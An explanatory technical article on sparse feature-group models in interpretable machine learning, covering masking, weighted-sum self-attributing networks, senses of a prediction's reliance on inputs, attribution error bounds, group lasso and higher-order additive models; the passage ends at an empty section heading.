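# Sparse feature-group models and what they show about a prediction's reliance on its inputs

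## What it means for a prediction to rely on part of its input

A sparse feature-group model is a predictive model that computes each output from a few small subsets of its input and shows those subsets along with the output. A hospital model of this kind might return a patient's risk of dying within a month, two short lists of test results, and how much each list added to the risk. Engineers build such models because the most accurate predictors, especially deep neural networks, mix every input value with every other through millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters which values mattered for a given patient. Whether showing the subsets fully solves this problem depends on what it means for a prediction to rely on some inputs and ignore others, and people use "rely on" in at least three ways.

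### Features, masks and groups

The input to a predictive model is a list of d values, x = (x₁, …, x_d). Each value is a feature, such as a column in a table of loan applications, a word in a review, or a square patch of an image. A feature group is a subset of the features that the model processes together and credits together for the prediction. For instance, if income and existing debt are in one group, the model can respond to the ratio between them, and it assigns the credit to the pair.

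A mask is a list of d zeros and ones that marks which features to keep. Multiplying the input by the mask, position by position, leaves the kept features unchanged and sets the rest to zero. But zero can also be a real value. If a feature counts a loan applicant's missed payments, a zero may mean that the applicant missed none or that the feature was masked, and nothing in the network's input distinguishes the two.

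Designers have therefore tried other ways to fill in a removed feature. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a special mask symbol outside the range of real values. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses a random draw from the feature's values across the dataset, where earlier methods had used zero or the feature's mean. The choice matters a good deal, because a model's output without a feature is undefined until someone specifies what replaces that feature.

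### Explaining a finished model, or building a visible one

A post-hoc explanation starts from an already trained model. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods. LIME perturbs the features around one input, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and reports the linear coefficients. SHAP averages the change in output from adding a feature to different subsets of the other features. Both work on almost any model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concede in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that such methods may be the only option for a model already in use.

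Post-hoc methods calculate these numbers separately from the prediction, which can make them unreliable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to standard training, which rewards only correct predictions. The network may never have been trained on inputs with missing features, so its output on such an input can be extrapolation that has little to do with those features' usual role. They also point out that two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations for the same input. They conclude that post-hoc methods can succeed, but that nothing in the training guarantees it.

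The alternative is to build a model whose output is assembled from visible parts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give a usable test for such models: the interpretable parts must lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. A term in a sum that produces the prediction passes this test, but a LIME coefficient fails because erasing it leaves the prediction unchanged. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, want medical models to be of this kind because post-hoc explanations are approximations and can mislead a clinician. The guarantee is still narrow. Madsen and colleagues call it "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", and a model can show exactly how its terms add up while the inside of each term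 remains as opaque as any neural network.

### The weighted sum

Most of the models in this family share one form:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i})$$

Here m is the number of groups, and G_i is the i-th group, a subset of the d features. The partial input x_{G_i} is the input with everything outside G_i masked. The function h turns this partial input into a prediction and can be anything from a linear function to a large pre-trained network. The weight w_i(x) can be a constant, a gate (a number that lets the group through or, when it is exactly zero, shuts it out), or an attention weight (one of a set of learned shares that sum to one). A group's contribution is its weight times the prediction from its partial input.

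A lender's model might have two groups. The first holds income and debt, and h predicts a 0.8 chance of repayment from these alone. The second holds missed payments and years in the current job, and h predicts 0.4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68. The display would show both groups with their contributions, which add up exactly to the output.

Several older and newer models are special cases of this form. A generalized additive model, a statistical method from the 1980s, puts each feature in its own group, sets every weight to one, and learns a separate smooth curve for each feature (so h differs from group to group). *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name self-attributing neural network for networks of this form and sorted earlier ones by their groups: neural additive models use single features, BagNet uses image patches, and FRESH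 uses one subset picked by attention scores. The Backpack language model, which Gao and colleagues describe, sums vectors for the senses of individual words, using non-negative weights that depend on the context, and predicts the next word from the total.

The form descends from the self-explaining neural networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who derived it by generalizing linear regression in three steps. A linear regression computes f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_dx_d plus a constant. They give three reasons why people can interpret it: the features are measured quantities, each coefficient gives the size and direction of a feature's effect, and the effects add without mixing. Their first step lets the coefficients depend on the input, so that a neural network computes θ(x) for each input. The second replaces the raw features with a small set of "basis concepts" h(x), such as subsets of the input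 selected by a zero-one mask. The third allows aggregating functions other than a sum, provided they keep the concepts' effects separate.

They warn that, without further constraints, a model with input-dependent coefficients is no more interpretable than any deep network. For any function f and a feature x₁ that is never zero, we can set w₁(x) = f(x)/x₁ and all the other weights to zero. The sum then equals f(x) exactly and attributes the prediction to x₁ alone, even though w₁ is computed from the whole input.

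Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola guard against this by requiring the coefficients to change slowly. During training they penalize the gap between the model's actual gradient and the gradient it would have if θ(x) were constant nearby, so that the model behaves like a linear one near each input. Accuracy on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one they tried. A later definition by You and colleagues keeps the weighted sum and requires each term to be computed from a stated subset of the features, but it has no stability condition.

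The input x therefore enters the formula in up to three places. It enters h through a mask, and it enters the weights w_i(x), often without one. If the model chooses its groups separately for each input, G_i also depends on x. Deleting a term from the sum is therefore different from changing one of the applicant's features. Deleting the income-and-debt term above lowers the output by exactly 0.56 if the other weight stays fixed. Changing the applicant's income may alter the first partial prediction, both weights, and the membership of the groups, so the total effect cannot be determined from the 0.56.

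### Few features, few groups, and who chooses them

A model can be sparse in its groups, meaning that each group contains few of the d features, or in its sum, meaning that few of the weights are nonzero. A neural additive model over 500 table columns has only one feature per group but 500 terms. FRESH has a single term, but its group may contain a hundred words of a long document.

The Sum-of-Parts model, described in its own section below, encourages both kinds of sparsity. Each group keeps only the top 20% of the features, and a function called sparsemax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one, sets the low weights to exactly zero. Five such groups could still cover the entire input if they did not overlap, so measuring how much of the input entered the sum requires taking the union of the groups. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) encourages both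 kinds of sparsity with a single penalty, which multiplies the probability that a group's gate is open by the share of all features in the group. A group with a tenth of the features and a gate that opens half the time has a penalty of 0.05 (before averaging over the groups), and halving either number halves the penalty.

Groups also differ in whether they are fixed for all inputs or selected for each one. In the cancer models that Bektaş and Gönen review, the fixed groups are pathways, sets of genes that take part in the same biological process, and training keeps or drops each whole pathway for all patients. Instance-wise selection picks features or groups separately for each input. *The Explanation Game* (2020) makes the same distinction between static selection, which permanently deletes features from the model, and dynamic selection, which happens at run time. With dynamic selection,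 a word that has no effect on the prediction for one review can determine the prediction for the next. Some models combine fixed groups with weights that vary by input.

Ellinson and colleagues use a café to illustrate the case for choosing a separate group of features for each input. Below 20°C, the café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate; at 20°C and above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. No single short list works for both kinds of day. Choosing a list for each day requires a selector, the part of the model that picks which features to keep based on the input, and a predictor, which computes the output from what is kept. Temperature matters every day because it determines which sales affect profit. But the selector could use temperature to pick the right sales figures and still leave it out of the displayed group.

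### Three senses of "the model relies on S"

Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's employment status, salary, and profit from their own business. The selector keeps the salary if the applicant is employed and the business profit if the applicant is self-employed. The predictor receives only that figure and approves the loan if it is above 30,000. Now consider an employed applicant with a salary of 40,000 and a weekend business that makes 5,000. The selector keeps the salary, the predictor approves the loan, and the display shows the group S = {salary}.

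**The final computation uses only S.** This is true of the loan model, because its predictor received only the salary. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) writes the design as m(x) = pred(sel(x)), and the claim holds for any model with this structure, however it was trained. When You and colleagues call a weighted sum faithful by construction, they mean a related property, that the displayed terms are the ones the model added up.

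**The output would not change if everything outside S changed.** This is false of the loan model. If the salary stays at 40,000 but the status changes to self-employed, the selector keeps the business profit of 5,000 instead, and the predictor refuses the loan. The decision depended on the employment status, which the selector read but the display left out. The set {employment status, salary} does pass, because when both are fixed, no change to the business profit can alter the decision. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call such a set a robust sufficient reason. Their definition specifies how far the other features may move, since a set can pass under small changes and fail under large ones.

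**S is enough to reach the same output.** To test this, one keeps S, replaces the other inputs with fillers, and reruns the whole model. Giving the salary directly to the predictor would not test this, because the selector might choose different features once the fillers are in place. The result depends on the filler. If the data code employed as 1 and self-employed as 0, filling with zeros describes a self-employed applicant with no profit, whom the model rejects. If the filler is a typical applicant who happens to be employed, the model approves, and {salary} is enough. Bassan and colleagues call a set that passes this test a baseline sufficient reason. They also define a probabilistic version, in which the fillers are drawn at random and the output must stay the same with at least a stated probability. If 95 of every 100 people with a salary of 40,000 are employed, and the other five have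 tiny businesses, then {salary} meets this definition at a threshold of 95%.

So one displayed group, in one small model, meets the first description, fails the second, and meets or fails the third depending on a choice made outside the model. A set that holds the output fixed against every change considered must also be enough under any filler drawn from that range of changes. Being the only thing the predictor read implies neither of the other two descriptions. A set can also hold the output fixed when the predictor read other inputs as well. For example, a dense network may process all twenty columns of an application and still refuse everyone with a current bankruptcy, whatever the other nineteen contain.

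The third sense does not always single out one set either. For the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing", *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* gives a rule that scores the review by its strongest favourable word about taste, and "good" and "refreshing" tie at 0.6. "Tastes" and "good" are therefore enough for the full score, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing".

The pattern in the toy loan model also appears in more realistic settings. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain who have a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury. Cardiac imaging is the best guide to the risk of death if the result is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal. A selector trained jointly with its predictor can use the troponin value to choose which scan to pass on, yet leave troponin itself out of the selection for every patient. The choice of scan then gives the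 predictor the information it would have got from the troponin value. This is a case of selection leakage, in which the choice of features carries information beyond the features' values.

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) give a text version. When a review contains "very good", their hypothetical model selects only "very" and returns the top score of 1. Given "very" alone, it selects nothing and returns a neutral 0.5. The top score therefore depended on "good", even though the model had not selected it. They call this a handshake between the selector and the predictor, and they check for it by running the model again on only the words it selected. They show that if the selector picks the same words again, the words it left out had no hidden influence of this kind.

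## Why crediting single features fails when features interact

The surest way to keep an unlisted feature from influencing a displayed term is to compute each term from one feature and give it a constant weight. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, did this for tables of data. Their model has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x_i)$$

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and each f_i is a small neural network whose only input is the feature x_i. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which effects add up, such as the log-odds for a yes-or-no question. Training adjusts all d networks together. Each f_i is then shifted to average zero over the training data, and β is adjusted to keep the predictions the same. A positive f_i(x_i) therefore means that this value of x_i raises the prediction above the baseline.

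### What the graphs of a neural additive model show

Because f_i has a single input, a graph of f_i against x_i shows everything the network does. Agarwal and colleagues call these graphs "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. Deleting a term and changing a feature can have quite different effects in a model with input-dependent weights, but here the two are easy to relate. If an applicant's income changes, the sum changes by the difference between the income graph's heights at the old and new values, whatever else is in the application.

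In a model of deaths in intensive care, one graph showed a sudden dip in predicted risk at a value of 332 for PFratio, a measure of how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood. Most patients had no PFratio measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Doctors often skip the test for patients who seem healthy in this respect, so the network had learned the lower risk of untested patients. An engineer who sees such a dip can redraw the curve. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the graphs do not show why the model learned a pattern, or what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure.

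The graphs describe the model exactly, but other graphs may fit the data equally well. Standard network units tend to smooth over sudden jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of the learned weight w. A small change in w can then produce a steep slope. On the intensive-care data, the new units gave much more jagged graphs than the standard ones, with almost the same accuracy.

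They also compared the additive models with linear models and with two kinds of model that can combine features freely. In the table, AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk (1 is perfect), and error is the root-mean-square error (lower is better).

| Task | Linear or logistic regression | Neural additive model | Unrestricted neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
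| Card fraud (AUC) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.532 |
| Credit scores (error) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 | 3.345 |

The additive model roughly matches the unrestricted network on the first two tasks, but its error on house prices is 14% higher. Location probably accounts for part of that gap. The graph for longitude jumps near the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles, and an additive model has to apply the same jump to every district at those longitudes, including rural ones hundreds of miles to the north. Whether a district is near San Francisco depends on its latitude and longitude together, and a sum of two separate curves can't fully express that.

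Leaving out feature interactions makes explanations easier to compute. For a general network, finding the smallest robust sufficient reason for a decision can take a number of calls to a verification program that grows exponentially with the number of features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives a method for neural additive models that needs only a logarithmic number of calls. But in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that allowing terms to combine even a bounded number of features makes the worst case as hard as for general networks.

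### Insertion error and deletion error

You and colleagues ask how well any set of credits can describe a function in which features interact. Call the target function t, the input x, and the contribution of group G_i to the prediction α_i. Let x_S be the input with every feature outside the set S replaced by zero, and x_{¬S} the input with every feature inside S replaced by zero. They define two errors:

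$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\, t(x_S) - t(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

$$\text{DelErr}(S) = \Big|\, t(x) - t(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{G_i \cap S \neq \emptyset} \alpha_i \Big|$$

For insertion, we start from a blank input, add the features in S, and compare the rise in the target with the total credit of the groups that S fully contains. For deletion, we remove S from the full input and compare the fall in the target with the total credit of the groups that lost at least one feature. The total error is the sum of these gaps over all 2^d subsets of the features. If each group is a single feature, both credit totals equal the summed credits of the features in S. Researchers run tests with the same names on trained models, but here we evaluate the true function on the masked inputs.

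Suppose the target is the product of two features, t = x₁·x₂, and x = (1, 1), so the target is 1. Removing either feature, or both, lowers it to 0. If the features have credits a and b, and the predicted fall is the sum of the credits of the removed features, the errors for the two single removals and the joint removal are |1 − a|, |1 − b| and |1 − a − b|. These cannot all be zero, because the single removals require a = b = 1 and the joint removal requires a + b = 1. The total error is at least 1, since (1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − a − b) = 1 for any a and b. Credits of (1, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0) all have a total error of exactly 1, so the measure cannot be used to choose between these different explanations. A single group {1, 2} with a credit of 1 has a total error of 0, because every removal breaks the group and the predicted fall is therefore always 1.

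**Two products that share a feature.** Let t = x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ and x = (1, 1, 1). The best per-feature credits for insertion include (0, 1, 0):

| Features inserted | Target | Sum of credits (0, 1, 0) | Error | Credits of groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, worth 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
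| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total error is 2, and no other per-feature credits can make it smaller. The credits for {2} and for {1, 3} must sum to the credits for all three features, but the target is 0 for {2}, 0 for {1, 3} and 2 for the full set, so the errors on those three subsets add up to at least 2. The two groups match the target in every row.

### The lower bounds and how they grow

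Theorem 2.3 in the paper extends the second example. It splits d features into three equal sets, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and adds the product of all features in S₁ and S₂ to the product of all features in S₂ and S₃. For any per-feature credits at the all-ones input, the total insertion error is at least the minimum value of a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program has one variable for each subset of features, requires that variable to be at least as large as the subset's error, and minimizes the sum of these variables.

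Every linear program has a dual, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum. Here, a dual solution assigns each subset a weight between −1 and 1 so that, for every feature, the weights of the subsets containing it sum to zero. The unknown credits then cancel, so the total error is at least the weighted sum of the known target values. Both hand calculations above used such weights. The first used 1, 1 and −1, and the second used −1 for {2}, −1 for {1, 3} and 1 for the full set.

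A parallel theorem bounds the deletion error for a single product of all d features. The same product would not work for insertion, because it stays at zero until every feature has been inserted. Giving every feature zero credit is therefore wrong only for the full set, for a total error of 1.

The theorems give a way to compute a bound for each d, but no formula for how it grows. You and colleagues solved the programs for up to 20 features and fitted curves to the results, which grow roughly as e^{0.665d} for deletion and e^{0.198d} for insertion. In the paper, they conjecture from these fits that the errors grow exponentially with dimension, but on a 2025 workshop poster they present this as a theorem.

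The conjectured growth for deletion is easy to confirm by hand. The total error is convex in the credits and stays the same if features swap credits, so some best solution gives every feature the same credit. When the number of features, d, is even, a credit of 2/d is optimal, and the total error is one less than the number of ways to choose half the features. That is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty.

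But the number of subsets also grows exponentially, and the average deletion error per subset falls from 0.25 with two features to about 0.18 with twenty. The insertion result looks even weaker as an average. With 18 features, giving every feature zero credit has a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, or about 0.0005 per subset.

The largest error on any one deletion, whether of one feature or several, better supports the concern about per-feature credits. Suppose no deletion error for the product of d features exceeds ε. Each credit must then be at least 1 − ε, while all d credits together can be at most 1 + ε. So ε is at least (d − 1)/(d + 1), which is a third for two features and about 0.90 for twenty. When many features interact in this way, any set of per-feature credits will be wrong by nearly the whole output for some deletion.

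### Why matching groups reach zero error

The positive counterpart is Theorem 2.4, under which m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error if a polynomial's terms involve m distinct sets of features. The construction makes each set a group and credits it with the value of its terms. Each term multiplies all the features in its set, so replacing any one of them with zero makes the term zero. A term therefore keeps its value exactly when all the features in its group are present, and the credits match the change in the polynomial's value for every insertion and deletion.

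An explanation can have zero error without being sparse or useful. For a product of 100 features, the zero-error group contains all 100, so the explanation credits the entire input with the entire output. The error measure does penalize combining separate terms into one group. On x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃, a single group of all three features has a total insertion error of 2, no better than per-feature credits. But the measure doesn't penalize the size or number of groups. The theorem covers every function of zero-one features, because each can be written as a polynomial, but a function of 20 features may need more than a million groups.

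The construction also depends on the filler being zero. Suppose we replace removed features in x₁·x₂ with 0.5, perhaps because that is their average. Removing one feature now lowers the target from 1 to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0.25. The best total deletion error for the single group {1, 2} is 0.25, the same as for per-feature credits. Reducing the error to zero takes three groups, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, with a credit of 0.25 each.

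### Bad credits and bad predictions are different failures

The proofs of the lower bounds do not establish You et al.'s conclusion that per-feature networks "cannot model even simple polynomials". They fix one input and cover all possible lists of credits for it, without considering how a model computes those credits or what it predicts on other inputs. The abstract of the first version, *Sum-of-Parts Models* (2023), is closer to what the proofs support, since it describes the problem as misleading feature attributions, not lost accuracy.

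A per-feature model with input-dependent weights can fit x₁·x₂ perfectly and still assign the wrong credits. If h(x₁) = x₁, w₁(x) = x₂ and w₂(x) = 0, the weighted sum equals x₁·x₂ for every input, including masked ones. At (1, 1), the first feature gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0. But removing the second feature changes the prediction from 1 to 0, so the total deletion error is 1. The second feature affects the prediction only through the first feature's weight, the route that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned about.

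Neural additive models have constant weights and cannot fit the function x₁·x₂. For any F = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), F(1, 1) + F(0, 0) equals F(1, 0) + F(0, 1). For x₁·x₂, these two sums are 1 and 0, so an additive model must be off by at least a quarter on at least one of the four inputs.

Ignoring interactions often reduces accuracy only slightly on real tabular data. Refaeli and colleagues compared additive models with versions that also had a term for every pair of features. The added terms raised test accuracy from 0.862 to 0.889 on California housing data and from 0.665 to 0.674 on criminal reoffending data, but did not change it on a heart-disease dataset.

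You et al. expect the loss to be much larger for images and text, where they describe the features as highly correlated. But their examples involve interaction, which is different from correlation. Two features that always take the same value are perfectly correlated, yet credits of (1, 1) describe x₁ + x₂ without error, while crediting single features leads to errors for x₁·x₂ even if the features are statistically independent. In their blog post on the work, they do mention errors that arise when "the features interact with each other". Images and text plausibly have plenty of interaction too. A patch of brown fur suggests a dog only alongside other patches, and "good" counts against a film when it follows "not".

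According to the paper, earlier self-attributing networks lose accuracy because their groups do not match the combinations of features that interact. Neural additive models use groups that are too small, BagNet's patches are too rigid, and FRESH has only one group. The lower bounds apply only to neural additive models, since BagNet and FRESH already group features. For those two, the argument is an analogy with polynomials, and nobody knows which polynomial, if any, describes "this photograph contains a beagle". The analogy still suggests that an image model should be able to use different groups for each image. A designer can group latitude and longitude once for a whole table, because they are the same two columns in every row, but a beagle can be anywhere in the frame, so the patches that need to be credited together vary between images.

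## Groups fixed for the whole dataset

When a designer fixes the groups for a whole table, training only determines which ones to keep. If the finished model never uses a group, changing that group cannot alter the output for any applicant or patient. The model also has no selector that could use the group without displaying it.

### The group lasso

The standard way to drop whole groups comes from linear regression. In *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, Yuan and Lin (2006) study how to select explanatory factors that often take up several columns each. A patient's region, for example, becomes a set of zero-one columns. The lasso, an older method that penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient, selects these columns individually. Yuan and Lin point out that it often keeps more factors than necessary, and that recoding a factor's columns can change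 which factors it keeps.

Their group lasso chooses the coefficients that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\| y - \sum_{j=1}^{J} X_j \beta_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sqrt{p_j}\, \|\beta_j\|$$

Here y is the list of outcomes, X_j holds the columns of group j, and β_j holds the group's p_j coefficients. The penalty uses the length of β_j, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number λ sets the penalty's strength, and the factor √p_j increases the penalty for larger groups. The method is the ordinary lasso when each group has one column.

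The penalty removes whole groups because the length is not squared. When a group's coefficients move away from zero, the penalty rises by λ√p_j per unit of length, whatever the direction. The fit improves by at most ‖S_j‖ per unit of length, where S_j measures how strongly each column in the group lines up with the part of the outcome that the other groups leave unexplained. If ‖S_j‖ is below λ√p_j, any move raises the penalty more than it improves the fit, so the best coefficients are exactly zero. A squared length is almost flat near zero, so a small enough move would nearly always improve the fit more than it raised the penalty. As *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks* (2019) notes, squaring turns the method into weighted ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but does not remove them.

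If the columns within each group are uncorrelated and have unit length, the best coefficients for one group, with the others held fixed, are

$$\beta_j = \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda\sqrt{p_j}}{\|S_j\|}\Big)_+ S_j$$

where the plus sign means that a negative factor becomes zero. Let the threshold λ√p_j be 2. For S_j = (3, 4), the length is 5, the factor is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, and the coefficients are (1.8, 2.4). For S_j = (0.6, 0.8), the length is 1, the factor would be −1, and the coefficients are (0, 0). Yuan and Lin's algorithm repeats this step for each group in turn until the coefficients settle.

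The table compares this step with three alternatives. The squared penalty here is the squared length itself, which divides every coefficient by three.

| S_j | Lasso, threshold 2 | Group lasso, threshold 2 | Squared penalty | Sparse group lasso, thresholds 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (1.8, 2.4) | (1, 1.33) | (1.45, 2.17) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.27) | (0, 0) |
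| (2.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.54, 0.11) | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

In the last row, the lasso drops two features because each is too weak to pass alone, while the group lasso keeps them because they pass together. In the third row, the second feature contributes little, but the group lasso keeps it because the first is strong.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, proposed the sparse group lasso to deal with weak members of strong groups. It adds the lasso's penalty to the group penalty. For uncorrelated columns, the new step moves each entry of S_j toward zero by one threshold, then shortens the resulting vector by a second threshold. With both thresholds at 1, (2.5, 0.5) becomes (1.5, 0) and then (0.5, 0), so the group stays in the model without its second feature. They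 tested the method on simulated data with 100 predictors in ten blocks of ten, where the number of relevant predictors varied among the informative blocks, and describe the result as a compromise between the lasso and the group lasso.

The group lasso also shrinks the groups it keeps. In the first row, (3, 4) loses two-fifths of its length even though it is well above the threshold. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, report that group lasso feature selection for neural networks tends to include unimportant features to compensate for this shrinkage. They instead use a concave penalty, which rises more slowly as the weights grow. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) warns that the plain group lasso may not converge on the right features even as the amount of data grows, and proves that an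 adaptive version does, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a particular activation function.

MAKL, one of the cancer models that Bektaş and Gönen review, uses a group lasso to choose among gene pathways. It matched the best available accuracy on data from thousands of patients while using a small fraction of the features.

### Dropping inputs from a neural network

The first layer of a neural network has a weight from each feature to each hidden unit, rather than a single coefficient per feature. In *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016) applied the group lasso penalty to these weights, treating all the weights from one feature as a group. If every weight in a group is zero, that feature cannot affect the output, however many layers follow. *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks* extends the idea to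 sets of features, so that training discards all the features in a set together.

The weights have to be exactly zero for this to hold. A later layer can multiply a signal by a thousand, so a first-layer weight of 0.001 may matter as much as a weight of 1. *NIMO* (Xu, Negri and Roth, 2025) addresses this by adding random noise to the first layer's output during training, which masks weak signals and makes them harder for later layers to restore.

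Their model, NIMO, is a linear regression with neural corrections:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j\, \beta_j \big(1 + g_j(x_{-j})\big), \qquad g_j(0) = 0$$

The features are standardized to average zero, and x_{−j} is the input without feature j. When all the other features are at their averages, the correction g_j is zero, and β_j is the effect of feature j, as in ordinary regression. For any other input, the term credited to feature j also depends on the other features.

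A feature can therefore affect a NIMO prediction through its own term, which disappears if β_j is zero, and through the corrections to other features' terms. The group penalty acts only on the network that computes the corrections, so a feature is completely unused only if its coefficient and its first-layer weights are all zero. In a test where the third of three features had no effect on the outcome, NIMO removed that feature from both its own term and the corrections.

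NIMO did well on larger simulations too. With 50 features and 200 training examples, its mean squared error was 0.38, against 1.74 for the next-best method and 13.7 for an ordinary network. But Xu and colleagues generated these data from formulas with the same form as the model. On three real datasets, its errors were broadly similar to the other methods' and the lowest on one. NIMO also cannot fit a function as simple as x₁² unless someone adds the square as an extra column, because the correction for a feature does not depend on that feature.

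### Additive models with terms over several features

A neural additive model gives each feature its own term. Refaeli and colleagues study the natural extension, in which a term can read a small set of features:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{H}} f_T(x_T)$$

Here 𝓗 is a fixed list of feature sets, and each f_T is a neural network whose only inputs are the features in T. The order of the model is the size of the largest set in 𝓗. A second-order model can have a term for latitude and longitude together, and an engineer can still plot that term as a map.

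The terms show how the model reached its score, but not which features were enough to determine the predicted class. To find those features, Refaeli and colleagues compute a provably sufficient explanation, which is a robust sufficient reason in Bassan and colleagues' sense. This is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same predicted class under any allowed change to the other features. In most of the experiments, those other features could each change by up to 0.1 standard deviations if they were continuous. The full set of features always qualifies, so the aim is to find the smallest set that does.

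The search is manageable if the terms share no features. Suppose a lender's model approves any score of at least zero, and an applicant scores 1.0. Changing the features in term A can lower the score by at most 0.7, those in term B by at most 0.4, and those in term C by at most 0.2. Because the terms share no features, all three maximum reductions can occur in the same input, so they add up. Letting the features in A and C vary lowers the score by at most 0.9, so the approval stands as long as the features in B are fixed. Letting all three vary could lower the score by 1.3 and reverse the decision.

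**Overlapping terms.** Adding the terms' worst cases can give the wrong result when two terms share a feature. In an example from the paper, one term depends on x₁ and x₂, another depends on x₂ and x₃, and each feature is 0 or 1. With x₁ and x₃ fixed at 1, the terms are −2 and 3 if x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 if x₂ is 1. The total is 1 either way, so {x₁, x₃} is sufficient. Adding the two worst cases gives −4, which is impossible because x₂ would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

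Refaeli and colleagues merge overlapping terms into components. They link any two features that appear in the same term, and each connected cluster of features becomes a component. Merging does not change the model's output. Because no two components share a feature, their worst-case losses add up exactly, and the method can find the smallest sufficient set for the original model.

The amount of computation depends on the size of the components, because the method requires a bound on the loss for every combination of features that might vary. A component of s features has 2^s − 1 such combinations, and a verification program has to bound each one unless the values are few enough to list. Thirty features split into ten components of three require 70 bounds. If the terms instead form a chain, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and so on up to {29, 30}, all thirty features belong to a single component, which requires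 more than a billion bounds even though no term uses more than two features.

When the components were kept small, the resulting explanations on nine tabular datasets were smaller on average than those from two simpler methods that remove features one at a time. On the HELOC credit data, they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the simpler methods. Keeping the components small lowered accuracy on California housing by about one percentage point compared with a model that had a term for every pair of features.

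Explanations soon became slow to compute as terms grew larger. On bike-sharing data, raising the order from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, and the largest component grew from four features to six. The average time per explanation rose from about four minutes to almost an hour, and only 31.8% of the fourth-order cases produced a usable explanation within the time limit.

When a model has a term for every pair of features, the terms merge into one component. For these models, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test that adds up the terms' worst cases even though the terms overlap. Any set of features that passes is sufficient, but a smaller set may be sufficient and still fail. For one patient whom the model judged free of heart disease, the method returned five features, including chest-pain type and the resting heart trace, while a simpler method returned eight. Refaeli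 and colleagues also say that no set of four or fewer features would be sufficient, but their theorem proves only that no such set passes the stricter test.

The size of an explanation also depends on how far the features are allowed to vary. The average explanation included 29% of the heart-disease features when they could vary by only 0.1 standard deviations, and 61% when they could vary over their full range in the data.

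**Fixed patches in images.** BagNet, an image classifier from 2019, uses a similar additive design. It runs the same network on each small square patch and averages the resulting class scores, so a viewer can see how much each patch contributed. The patches lie on a fixed grid, and all of them enter the average. The model can respond to a combination of features only if the combination fits inside one patch. An ear in one patch and a tail in another can each add to the score for "dog", but their relative position has no effect. The patches also overlap, so merging them as Refaeli and colleagues merge terms would join the whole image into one component.

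### Learning the groups from data

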